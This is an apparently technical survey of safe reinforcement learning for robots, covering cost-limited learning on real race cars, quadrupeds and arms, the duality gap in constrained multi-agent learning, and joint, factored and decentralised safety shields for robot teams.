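The real car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Wendl and colleagues started with a prior policy from a simulator and ran the experiment five times. The return roughly doubled, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. They then replaced the simulator with 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of real driving, and again improved the return within the limit.

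Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost meets the limit in every training run. They assume that the prior policy is safe and that the robot's true motion lies within the model's range of uncertainty. The first assumption is hard to meet, because someone has to know that the policy is safe on the real robot before any learning happens there. In their simulated tests, they used SPiDR to produce the prior policies.

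Another difficulty is that the test counts harm that has happened but not risks the robot has taken and survived, so it has the same problem as the δ-shield at the three doorways. With a limit of 20% and a prior policy that slows down, the test would let the robot keep its speed both times, for a total risk of 27.1%, even with a perfect model. The theorem therefore seems to need a further condition when the outcome of a single step is this random.

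### Meeting the limit in every plausible model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy to meet the cost limit in each of several models that fit the data, instead of penalizing disagreement between the models. Suppose the limit is 15 and five models predict costs of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 25 for a policy. The average is only 12, but the robot may not use the policy because the fifth model's prediction exceeds the limit.

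They also replace the exploration bonus with a second constraint that requires each run to pass through enough states where the model is uncertain. If the policy with the highest predicted return already does this, the constraint has no effect. Once no safe policy can satisfy it, the robot has little left to learn and exploration ends.

The theory describes the robot's motion with Gaussian processes, a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction. Enough random models must be drawn for at least one to be close to the truth. For a confidence of $1-\delta$, the sufficient number is

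$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\big(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \phi)}\big)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits how far the truth can be from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required accuracy becomes stricter. With seven state variables, $B = \phi = 1$ and 99% confidence, this comes to about 167,000 models. Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks on hardware, and state that this version is a heuristic to which the theorems do not apply.

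The hardware test used the same kind of car and task as SOOPER. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so hitting a tyre twice as fast quadrupled the cost, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact. The car started with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but slow policy and learned over 75 runs. It achieved a higher return than that policy and stayed within the limit. A version that started with the same data but applied the limit only to the average prediction had higher costs during training. The two versions differed only in this respect, so the comparison is good evidence that the pessimism made the car safer.

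### Limits that apply at every step

All the trials described so far limit the expected total cost of a run. An arm that could break its own joints or strike a table needs limits at every step. ATACOM, the safety layer that steers commands along the edge of the safe set, provides them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) applies it to a KUKA arm that plays air hockey, including on a real table, where a second robot resets the puck. According to Magliano and colleagues, this work showed that an arm can refine a policy on the real table.

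With a perfect model, the arm never crosses a limit. The analysis also covers model error and outside disturbances. Suppose they push the arm towards a limit at up to $\omega$ metres per second, and the controller pushes it back at $\lambda$ times the distance by which it has crossed. The two balance at a distance of

$$\frac{\omega}{\lambda}.$$

With $\omega = 0.05$ m/s and $\lambda = 10$ per second, the arm may cross the limit by up to 5 mm, so a designer can set the limit 5 mm inside the true one. The hard guarantee then depends on a correct value for $\omega$.

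When a limit depends on the distance to a person, $\omega$ is larger because the controller has to estimate that person's velocity, for example from two successive positions. An error of 0.5 m/s in this estimate would allow the robot to come 5 cm too close.

The designer also has to know the limits in advance. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a version of ATACOM that learns these limits from data, but the robot has to enter unsafe states to learn them, which makes training on a real robot difficult. This version also could not solve the full air hockey task with a seven-joint arm.

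### How much the trials can establish

The table lists the five trials with a limit on expected cost.

| Robot and source | Where it learned | Size of the trial | Cost | Return | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car, As and colleagues | Simulation only | 5 trials per policy | Within the limit | Higher than with domain randomisation | Domain randomisation was far above the limit |
| Go1, As and colleagues | Simulation only | 10 trials per policy | Within the limit, no falls | Similar to domain randomisation | Domain randomisation was far above the limit, and RAMU usually fell |
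| Race car, Wendl and colleagues | Simulation, then the car | 5 repetitions | Average within the limit | About twice the prior policy's | Prior policy |
| Race car, Wendl and colleagues | Recorded data, then the car | 5 repetitions | Average within the limit | Higher than the prior policy's | Prior policy |
| Race car, Vignola and colleagues | Recorded data, then the car | 3 repetitions of 75 runs | Average within the limit | Higher than the prior policy's | A limit on the average prediction led to higher costs |

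These trials are too few to show that harm is rare. If the ten Go1 trials per policy covered five trained policies, which fits the reported percentages, SPiDR had 50 trials without a fall. Even if all 50 were independent, the true chance of a fall could be almost 6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that made 100 trips a day would fall about six times a day. The car's costs are reported as averages, which can also hide a bad run.

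The trials are not independent either. Four of the five used a remote-controlled race car, and Yarden As of ETH Zurich is an author of all three papers. The two trials on the Go1 and the KUKA arm add other kinds of robot, but the two robots had different kinds of limit and used different methods, so neither trial confirms the other.

Several broader claims have been tested only in simulation. SPiDR and SOOPER both stayed within their limits with camera images as input, but only on a simulated cart with a pole. SOOPER's tolerance of random errors in the motor commands was also shown only in simulation, as was the faster learning that Magliano and colleagues report for their version of ATACOM. Their simulated KUKA arm sometimes slightly exceeded its limits because the safety layer's model left out the motors' torque and the controller that turns velocity commands into torque. They leave learning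 from scratch on a real air hockey robot to future work.

The learning methods tested on the car also require someone to return it to its starting position after each run. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both name learning without such resets as an open problem. The car learned among stationary tyres in a closed arena, but a delivery robot would have to learn without resets while people walk past.

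## Cost limits for several robots

When a hospital runs several delivery robots, someone has to decide whose collisions a cost limit counts. The usual model is a *constrained Markov game*, which adds cost functions and limits to a Markov game. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces it to work by Altman and Shwartz in 2000. With decentralised execution, each robot $i$ has its own policy $\pi^i$, and the probability of a joint action $a = (a^1,\dots,a^n)$ in state $s$ is a product:

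$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid s).$$

Each robot therefore makes its random choices independently of the others, which turns out to matter a great deal for cost limits.

### One limit each or one for the team

A designer can give every robot its own limit or set one limit for the team's total cost. Suppose each of 50 robots has a collision in 1% of its runs, independently of the others. If each makes one run, the chance of at least one collision is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. For that chance to fall to 1%, each robot can collide in only one run in 5,000. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 collision-free runs per robot.

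In a real corridor the robots also get in each other's way. Ten robots form 45 pairs that could collide and 50 form 1,225, so a robot that stayed within its own limit in a small fleet may exceed it in a larger one.

A team limit of 0.5 expected collisions per run allows the same total as 50 individual limits of 0.01, but it also allows one robot to hit something on every second run while the other 49 never do. Individual limits prevent this, but they also prevent a robot in an empty basement from passing its unused allowance to one on a busy ward.

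If the robots belong to different companies and have different rewards, there may be no single best joint policy. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) gives the usual definition of a solution for individual limits: every player meets its own limits, and no player can increase its reward by changing only its own policy while still meeting its limits. The rest of this section mostly concerns teams that share a reward.

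Both kinds of limit apply to an average. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) criticise existing methods for limiting only the discounted total cost, which does not guarantee safety at every moment.

### Robots without a shared coin

Suppose two robots have to carry a heavy load through a hazardous zone. The team earns a reward of 1 if both enter and 0 otherwise. Each robot that enters adds 0.5 to the team's cost, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.5.

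If the robots enter independently with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected return is $pq$ and their expected cost is $0.5(p+q)$. The limit requires $p + q \le 1$, so the return is at most 0.25. If the robots share one fair coin toss and both enter only on heads, their expected return is 0.5 within the same limit.

| Joint policy | Expected return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ever enters | 0 | 0 |
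| Each enters with probability 0.5, independently | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One shared coin decides for both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both always enter | 1 | 1 |

Now put a price $\lambda$ on the cost instead of a limit:

$$L(p,q,\lambda) = pq - \lambda\,\big(0.5p + 0.5q - 0.5\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, $L$ is linear in $p$ and in $q$ separately, so it has a maximum where each robot either always enters or never enters. If both enter, $L = 1 - 0.5\lambda$. If neither enters, $L = 0.5\lambda$, and if only one enters, $L = 0$. The dual function is the largest of these three values, and its minimum is 0.5, at $\lambda = 1$. Since the best independent policy achieves 0.25, the duality gap is 0.25.

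With one robot and two routes, the right Lagrange multiplier made every mixture of the routes equally good, so the best policy at least tied for the highest value. Here the best independent policy is exactly at the cost limit, so its value is 0.25 for every multiplier. For every multiplier, some other policy has a value of at least 0.5, so no multiplier can lead a learning algorithm to the best independent policy.

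The proof that one robot has no duality gap, by Paternain and colleagues, relies on averaging the visit frequencies of two policies to obtain the frequencies of a third. That step fails here. The average of "both enter" and "neither enters" is the shared coin, which independent robots cannot reproduce. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, state the extra condition that the frequencies must satisfy. For two robots it is

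$$\rho(s,a^1,a^2)\,\rho(s) = \rho(s,a^1)\,\rho(s,a^2),$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the frequency of state $s$, and $\rho(s,a^i)$ is the frequency with which robot $i$ takes action $a^i$ there. For the shared coin, the left side is 0.5 when both enter and the right side is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

This condition adds quadratic equations to the linear program for a constrained problem, and no known algorithm solves every large problem of that kind quickly. The difficulty arises only when a team has a cost limit. A limit causes no such difficulty for a single robot, and a cooperative team without a limit has an optimal policy that needs no random choices.

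### When the gap appears and what it does to learning

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is positive exactly when every optimal joint policy needs coordinated random choices. The gap is zero for two robots on separate routes, whose rewards and costs simply add up.

In one example, two agents earn a reward whenever they choose the same one of two options. The limits require them to choose each option together at least one-sixteenth of the time. Agents that coordinate their choices can achieve a return of 2, but independent agents can achieve only 1.25. The standard algorithm, which adjusts penalty weights and policies in turn, switches between always choosing the first option and always choosing the second, and each breaks one of the limits.

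The convergence theorem reflects this. As training continues, the return approaches or exceeds that of the best independent policy, but the bound on the weighted violation includes a term, equal to twice the duality gap, that more training does not remove.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) claims a zero gap for cooperative teams whose members have different information, which seems to conflict with the load-carrying example. The proof uses a minimax theorem that requires a convex set of policies. Choosing between two joint policies with a common coin averages their returns, but averaging each robot's probabilities separately does not. The load-carrying example therefore shows that the gap is not always zero when robots randomise separately, so a theorem claiming a zero gap must assume either common randomness or further restrictions on the problem.

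Even without a duality gap, the optimal Lagrange multiplier can lead to the wrong policy. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) gives a two-agent example in which three joint policies are equally good at the optimal multiplier. The first stays within the cost limit, and neither agent can gain by changing its own policy. The second exceeds the limit. The third stays within it, but either agent could get more reward by changing its own policy.

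One remedy is to give the robots a shared coin. *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) assumes a referee that draws a joint action and recommends to each agent its part. Delivery robots could instead store the same list of random numbers before they set out, and would then need no central controller to coordinate their choices. They would still have to agree on the current state, or they might use the same number for different decisions. If price learning produces "both enter" in some rounds and "neither enters" in others, the robots can also share a coin by loading their policies from the same randomly chosen round for each run.

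Chen and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use Lagrange multipliers. In each round, the team checks its cost limits in random order. If it finds one exceeded by more than a set tolerance, every robot changes its policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise, every robot changes its policy to raise the return. With this method, the error depends on how far the advantage of a joint action differs from the sum of the robots' individual advantages. In the load-carrying example with $p = q = 0.5$, entering has an advantage of 0.25 for each robot considered alone, which gives a sum of 0.5, but the joint advantage is 0.75 if both enter.

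In the example with two options, this method comes close to the best independent policy from suitable starting points. But Chen and colleagues also construct a problem with the opposite result. The agents earn a reward only if both choose the first option, and they must make the same choice 90% of the time. The pricing method finds the best policy in one round. If the agents' probabilities of choosing the first option initially sum to 1, the other method keeps the sum at 1, so the agents never match more than half the time.

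### Why robots cannot all update at once

The bound behind CPO compares one robot's old and new policies while everything else stays the same. In a team, each robot's environment includes the other robots, which change their policies as they learn.

Suppose two robots approach a doorway from opposite sides, and each enters immediately with probability 0.4. They collide if both enter, so the expected number of collisions is 0.16, which is below the limit of 0.2. Either robot alone could raise its probability to 0.5 and stay within the limit, because $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. If both do so, the expected number of collisions rises to 0.25, which is above the limit.

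The simplest repair is to take turns. The first robot raises its probability to 0.5, and the second then calculates with this new value and finds no room to raise its own. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, turn this idea into an algorithm, known as MACPO, for robots with a shared reward and individual cost limits. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm estimates the advantages of joint actions for the return, and of each robot's own actions for its own costs.
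2. It puts the robots in a random order, so that no robot always goes first.
3. Each robot in turn chooses the policy with the highest predicted return, given the new policies of the robots before it. Its predicted cost must stay within its limit, and its policy may move only a short distance.

The return calculation relies on the fact that the advantage of a joint action exactly equals the first robot's advantage, plus the second robot's advantage once the first has acted, and so on. In the load-carrying example, the first robot's entry raises the expected return from 0.25 to 0.5, an advantage of 0.25. The second robot's entry then raises it from 0.5 to 1, an advantage of 0.5. These add up to the correct joint advantage of 0.75, whereas robots that calculated separately would get only 0.5.

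### What the multi-agent guarantee assumes

For costs, Gu and colleagues use a simpler model in which robot $i$'s cost depends on the shared state and its own action. A collision that depends on two simultaneous actions does not fit this model directly, but a designer can charge both robots one step later, when the contact is part of the state. Their bound is

$$J_{C^i}(\bar\pi) \le J_{C^i}(\pi) + L^i(\bar\pi^i) + \nu^i \sum_{h=1}^{n} D^{\max}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu^i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_{C^i}|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

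Here $\pi$ and $\bar\pi$ are the old and new joint policies, $L^i$ is the predicted change in cost from robot $i$'s own update, and $D^{\max}$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in any state. The last term accounts for the different states that the combined updates may lead to. It is a sum over robots, so a larger team needs smaller steps.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 0.1, $\nu^i$ is 3,960. If ten robots each change their policies by a divergence of 0.01, the last term is 396, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. Reducing the term to 1 would require each robot's divergence to be about 400 times smaller. The single-robot bound was already too loose to give a useful limit on the number of collisions, and adding robots makes it looser.

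In theory, the team's return never falls and every robot stays within its limits after every round. This guarantee requires safe initial policies, exact advantages for every state and joint action, exact solutions to each robot's problem, and robots that all observe the whole state. However, the practical algorithm can start from unsafe policies.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the team finds the best policy. In the load-carrying example, suppose each robot has a limit of 0.25. If both start by entering with probability 0.1, each gains by raising its own probability, and they reach the best independent policy. If both start with probability 0, neither can gain by entering alone, so both stay out.

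The practical version of MACPO replaces the largest divergence with an average one and uses the same approximations and recovery steps as CPO. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that sampling errors, these approximations and a limited search for the step size all prevent a guarantee for every run.

Gu and colleagues also propose MAPPO-Lagrangian, a multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian. The robots again update in sequence, and each has its own multipliers for its costs. In a later review, Gu and colleagues note that MAPPO-Lagrangian takes less computing time on most difficult tasks but does not guarantee hard constraints.

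### Joints of one body

In most of the MACPO paper's experiments, the "agents" are parts of one simulated robot. In one version of the four-legged Ant, four agents control two joints each, and in one version of HalfCheetah, two agents control three joints each. In the test closest to separate robots, two arms have to fit a peg into a hole.

Across five random seeds per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian brought costs to zero or almost zero, even when the starting policies were unsafe. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally had higher returns than MACPO, but its cost was less steady early in training. Three multi-agent methods without cost limits did little to avoid the unsafe areas, and one of them, HAPPO, had the highest return on every task.

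These tests show that several policies can learn to respect limits together, but they are weaker evidence for a fleet of delivery robots. The legs of one body stay attached to each other, and a single computer could control them all. Delivery robots meet, separate and lose sight of one another, and a new robot may join at any time. Gu and colleagues left tests on physical machines to future work.

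*Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the sequential idea to two separate four-legged robots that move a load together. The robots share one reward and one cost, and the method estimates each robot's contribution to the return in turn. Each robot then follows its own policy. This setup is closer to the hospital case, though the robots are still a fixed pair with a common task.

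### Who pays for a shared cost

A team limit does not identify which robot should become more careful. If all 50 robots learn from the total number of collisions, each receives a very noisy signal. Suppose one robot halves its risk from 1% to 0.5% per run. The expected team total falls by 0.005, but the total has a standard deviation of about 0.7 between rounds of runs. It would take about 20,000 rounds for the standard error to shrink to the size of the change, compared with about 400 using a record of the robot's own collisions.

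Individual records do not always determine how to divide blame between robots. When two robots collide in a doorway, either could have prevented it by waiting. If a robot's blame is the harm it would have prevented by acting differently, each is to blame for the whole collision, and the total blame is two collisions. Splitting the blame equally corrects the total but ignores that waiting may have worse consequences for one robot than for the other.

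Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, begin with such a case, in which two delivery robots meet at a narrow corridor and one has an urgent package. Their method, LiRA, keeps a single multiplier $\lambda$ for the shared cost and learns how to divide it. Robot $i$ trains on the reward

$$r_i - N\lambda w_i\,c,$$

where $N$ is the number of robots, $c$ is the shared cost, and the shares $w_i$ sum to 1. Equal shares give the ordinary Lagrangian method.

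Suppose the urgent robot loses 6 by waiting, the other robot loses 2, and the multiplier is 10. With equal shares, each robot loses 10 in a collision. If each expects the other to enter, both wait. With shares of 0.2 and 0.8, the urgent robot loses 4 in a collision and the other loses 16, so the urgent robot enters, the other waits, and there is still no collision.

Giving each robot its own multiplier may not help, because multipliers that start at the same value and respond to the same total cost remain equal.

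LiRA finds the shares by trial. In the main setting for one of its tests, it makes eight copies of the current learners and trains each copy for two updates. It then measures the sum of the agents' returns, shifts the shares in the direction that should raise this sum, and discards the copies. The calculation also has to account for how the shares change the policies, and therefore the data collected for the second update. The real learners then train for ten updates with the new shares, so there are 16 trial updates for every ten real ones.

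The table compares this method with equal shares and with separate multipliers. Each entry gives the sum of returns, with the cost in brackets. Returns are in thousands for the buildings and in millions for the inventory task. The inventory task also has a second limit, which all three methods met.

| Task | Cost limit | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
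| 3 buildings sharing a power limit | 28.76 | −16.87 (28.44) | −16.87 (28.44) | −14.51 (28.73) |
| 400 agents managing inventory | 20.35 | −596.31 (21.51) | −597.27 (21.56) | −591.36 (21.30) |
| 7 agents harvesting a resource | 68.00 | 42.73 (33.24) | 44.73 (33.38) | 50.27 (36.82) |
| 4 simulated cars | 1.00 | 49.72 (1.017) | 60.94 (1.337) | 64.26 (0.890) |

In the driving task, which is the most relevant to robots, learned shares gave the highest return and the fewest safety events. But across six training runs, the returns had a standard deviation of about 13 with separate multipliers and 20 with learned shares, so the difference of about 3 between their averages may be due to chance. In the harvesting task, the agents used only about half of the permitted cost, so we can learn little from it about how to divide a limit that restricts what agents do.

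The method is also sensitive to its settings in the building task. Cao and colleagues tried six variations, each with one setting changed. All six exceeded the cost limit on average, and three had a lower return than equal shares.

Cao and colleagues prove that changing the shares can change the total return while every cost that has reached its limit stays there. The theorem requires convex costs and other conditions that neural networks violate. Each robot's share is also the same in every state. In a hospital, the robot with the urgent package changes from one delivery to the next, so a fixed share would often give priority to the wrong robot. Cao and colleagues suggest extending the method to shares that vary with the state, but these would be harder to learn.

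### Training without a central computer

A central computer can add up the team's costs during training and set one multiplier, even if the robots later act alone. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) formulates the problem this way, with common limits on the team's total discounted costs. But if the robots have different owners, those owners may be unable or unwilling to send all their data to one place.

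In a *distributed primal-dual method*, each robot updates its own policy and exchanges information with its neighbours. For example, each robot might keep its own copy of the team's multiplier, adjust it for its own collisions, and then average it with its neighbours' copies. If three robots that are all neighbours have copies of 18, 20 and 25, averaging gives each of them 21. In a larger network, the robots need several exchanges to reach a common value, and until then they train with different multipliers.

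The duality gap may be positive even when the robots agree. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) allows for this gap in a cooperative team and derives a bound on it for policies with a limited number of parameters.

*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent its own limit and avoids sharing multipliers across the whole network, because they could reveal private information. An agent's policy may depend on the states and policy parameters of other agents within a chosen number of links. Each agent keeps local estimates of those parameters and exchanges sensitive ones only with its immediate neighbours. Nearby robots can therefore respond to one another, but only if they can communicate.

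Dai and colleagues show convergence to an approximately *stationary* policy, one that small changes can barely improve. Such results are common for distributed methods, but Chen and colleagues object that those in earlier work do not show how good the final policy is or how far it exceeds its limits. In the load-carrying example, a policy under which neither robot ever enters is stationary and within its limit, but it never delivers the load.

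## Shields for several robots

A designer can build a shield for a team in the same way as for one robot, by treating the team as a single robot whose state includes every robot's position and whose commands are joint actions. The proof of safety applies unchanged.

However, the problem grows very quickly with the number of robots. One robot with five actions on a 9×9 grid has 81 × 5 = 405 combinations of position and action to check. Four such robots have $81^4$, or about 43 million, joint positions and $5^4 = 625$ joint actions, which makes about 27 billion combinations. If only relative positions matter, two robots have 289 joint positions instead of 6,561, but four robots still have about 24 million.

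### One shield for the whole team

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues built a joint shield of this kind, which they call *centralised*, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021). It is a post-shield that replaces an unsafe joint action by changing as few robots' actions as possible. Each robot whose action it changes receives a small penalty.

Suppose two delivery robots are in neighbouring cells of a narrow corridor, robot 1 on the left and robot 2 on the right. If robot 1 stays and robot 2 tries to move left, the shield makes robot 2 stay and penalises only robot 2. If each tries to enter the other's cell, they would still collide if the shield stopped only one. The smallest change is to make one robot back away while the other advances. Choosing the smallest change does not determine which robot backs away, so it could be the one carrying an urgent package.

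ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed joint shields for two robots on four grid maps, but failed to do so for three or more.

### Dividing the floor between shields

Their alternative, *factored* shielding, divides the floor into blocks and gives each block its own shield. Every time step has three stages:

1. The algorithm assigns each robot to the shield of the block it is in. A robot that is about to cross a border belongs to both shields, as a request to leave one block and a request to join the other.
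2. Each shield checks the joint action of its robots and replaces unsafe actions with a default, such as staying put.
3. A robot crosses the border only if both shields approve. Otherwise it stays where it is.

For example, a corridor of six cells might have one shield for cells 1 to 3 and another for cells 4 to 6. Robot 1 stays in cell 3, and robot 2 tries to move there from cell 4. The left-hand shield blocks the move, so robot 2 stays in cell 4, even if the right-hand shield had allowed it to leave. A third robot moving into cell 4 at the same moment would hit robot 2, so the right-hand shield keeps other robots out of cell 4 until robot 2 has left.

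If the 81-cell grid is divided into nine blocks of 3×3 cells, each robot has ten possible positions relative to a block: one of its nine cells, or outside it. Four robots then have $10^4$ joint positions per block instead of 43 million, and a block that admits at most two robots needs only 100. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) objects that this saves little unless very few robots ever interact. If ten robots may wait for the same lift, for example, the shield for that block has to handle all ten.

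ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield with CQ-learning, an algorithm in which each robot takes account of the other only when they conflict. The table shows the average return after 1,000 training runs, with the average number of collisions in brackets.

| Map | No shield | Joint shield | Factored shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 (0.4) | 93.9 (0) | 93.7 (0) |
| Pentagon | 89.0 (0.2) | 88.4 (0) | 84.9 (0) |
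| MIT | 30.4 (0.9) | 73.9 (0) | 38.0 (0) |
| SUNY | 84.8 (0.3) | 88.4 (0) | 83.8 (0) |

Both shields prevented every collision, and the joint shield also raised the return on three maps. The factored shield had a lower return than the joint shield on every map, with the largest gap on MIT. One reason may be the delay when robots move between shields. Without a shield, higher collision penalties did not reliably eliminate collisions under independent Q-learning, in which each robot ignores the others' choices, and on two maps the robots learned to give up on reaching their targets.

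Factored shields also worked for four simulated particles that had to cross one another's paths, a team too large for the joint shield. Across 20,000 training runs, the unshielded particles collided 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in another, but the shielded ones never collided. In the second layout, the shielded team earned less reward than the unshielded team.

Fixed blocks are poorly suited to robots that gather in different places at different times. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* proposes shields that merge and split as the situation changes, and claims formal safety guarantees for them. But Brorholt and colleagues point out that the dynamic shields of Xiao, Lyu and Dolan check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so the robots could still reach a state from which a later collision is unavoidable.

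### A doorway without a controller

All these shields compare the robots' intended actions before any robot moves, which requires fast and reliable communication. With decentralised execution, each robot has only a *mask*, a list of actions it may choose from without knowing the others' choices.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two robots that each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe, and (1,0) has the highest reward. In the hospital, 1 could mean entering a narrow doorway and 0 could mean waiting. Suppose robot 1 has the urgent package, so the team earns 10 if only robot 1 enters, 6 if only robot 2 enters, and 0 if both wait.

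A joint shield blocks (1,1) and allows the other three joint actions. Separate masks cannot do this, because the robots may choose any combination of the actions their masks contain:

| Robot 1 may choose | Robot 2 may choose | Possible joint actions | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0,0) | 0 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | 10 |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0), (0,1) | 6 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | All four, including (1,1) | Unsafe |

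If each mask has to be safe whatever the other robot does, neither robot may enter and the reward is 0. If robot 2 promises to wait, meaning that its own shield enforces this restriction, robot 1 can safely enter, which restores the best joint action. However, the team can then no longer use (0,1), even when robot 1 has no reason to enter.

### Splitting a joint shield

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start with a joint shield and split it into one shield per robot. For every state of the joint shield and every observation, the algorithm does the following:

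1. It picks any safe joint action and puts each robot's part of it into that robot's mask.
2. It considers adding one further action to one robot's mask, and lists all the joint actions that would then become possible.
3. It adds the action if all of these are safe and every robot could still work out the shield's next state. Otherwise it rejects the action.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every action of every robot.

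At the doorway, the algorithm might start with (0,0). If it checks robot 1 first, it lets robot 1 enter because (1,0) is safe. It then forbids robot 2 to enter, because that would make (1,1) possible. Robot 1 now has what Melcer and colleagues call "right of way". If the algorithm checks robot 2 first, robot 2 has right of way and the best reward falls from 10 to 6. The algorithm ignores reward, so the urgent package gets priority only by chance.

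Step 3 also requires that each robot can track the shield's state without knowing the other robots' actions. Suppose each robot controls a valve through which water flows irregularly. When no water flows, the other robots cannot tell whether the valve is closed or the flow has paused. If the shield's next state depends on which is true, the algorithm has to exclude actions that would create this ambiguity.

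The safety proof assumes that the joint shield is correct and that all robots can independently work out the same description of the situation, such as their relative positions. If the joint shield already has the form of separate masks and creates no ambiguity, splitting it excludes none of the joint actions it allows. Otherwise, the team keeps at least one safe joint action in every state, but the masks may exclude the best one.

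In the grid tests, the joint shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the separate shields allowed 22.07. These averages cover all shield states, including those where the robots are far apart. The lost actions occur mostly near another robot, so the loss would matter more in a crowded corridor.

The next table compares the learned policies. "Momentum" is a task with two particles that cannot stop immediately and observe only their relative positions. Each entry shows the average return and its standard error, with the number of violations in 100 test runs in brackets. There were no violations with either kind of shield.

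| Test | Joint shield | Separate shields | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR, random starts | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 83.6 ± 1.4 (2.0) |
| MIT, random starts | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 0.9 (0.4) |
| Pentagon, random starts | 88.4 ± 0.4 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 0.3 (0.9) |
| SUNY, random starts | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 (0.4) |
| Momentum, fixed starts | 70.9 ± 5.8 | 82.8 ± 2.3 | 67.8 ± 3.0 (34.3) |
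| Momentum, random starts | 70.8 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 33.2 ± 2.4 (115.7) |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield consistently does better. That is fair overall, but with random starts, splitting the shield lowered the score by 8 points on Pentagon and 5 on SUNY, more than two standard errors in each case. In the momentum task the separate shields did better, perhaps because robots coordinate more easily when they have fewer choices.

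Splitting the joint shield takes time proportional to its size, and took less than 30 seconds here. But the method requires computing the joint shield first, so it does not help with four robots and 43 million positions. The model can also contain errors; Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions with subtle but serious bugs before they had a correct one. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the same three researchers learn a shield without a given model or safety rule, for cooperative teams that observe the whole state. This saves the designer work, but removes the usual basis for a safety proof.

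### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute a small shield for each robot instead of one joint shield. Their main example is a line of cars. Every second, each car brakes, coasts or accelerates, and it observes only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. The front car moves at random, within known limits.

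The obvious rule for each car is to keep a safe distance from the car in front. A shield can guarantee this for car 1, the rearmost car. No such shield exists for car 2, because car 1 might hit it from behind. Both cars would then come to a standstill, and car 2 could no longer control its distance from car 3. Letting car 2 observe car 1 would not help, since car 2 has no action that prevents the crash.

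The solution is to let car 2 rely on car 1's shield. This is *assume-guarantee* reasoning, which computer scientists have long used to verify programs with several parts:

1. Compute a shield for car 1 that keeps it from hitting car 2, with no assumptions about the behaviour of the other learners.
2. Remove from the model every event in which car 1 hits car 2.
3. In this smaller model, compute a shield that keeps car 2 from hitting car 3.
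4. Continue to the front of the line.

Each car relies only on promises from cars with lower numbers. Without such an order, the safety argument could be circular, with car 1 safe only because car 2 is, and car 2 safe only because car 1 is. The doorway example also has a valid order, because robot 2 can promise to wait without relying on any other robot, and robot 1 can then rely on that promise.

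Separate shields were much faster to compute than a joint shield. With three cars, two of them learning, the joint shield was less than 3% computed after 12 hours. When Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For a line of ten cars with the full range of gaps, they computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and copied it for all nine learners.

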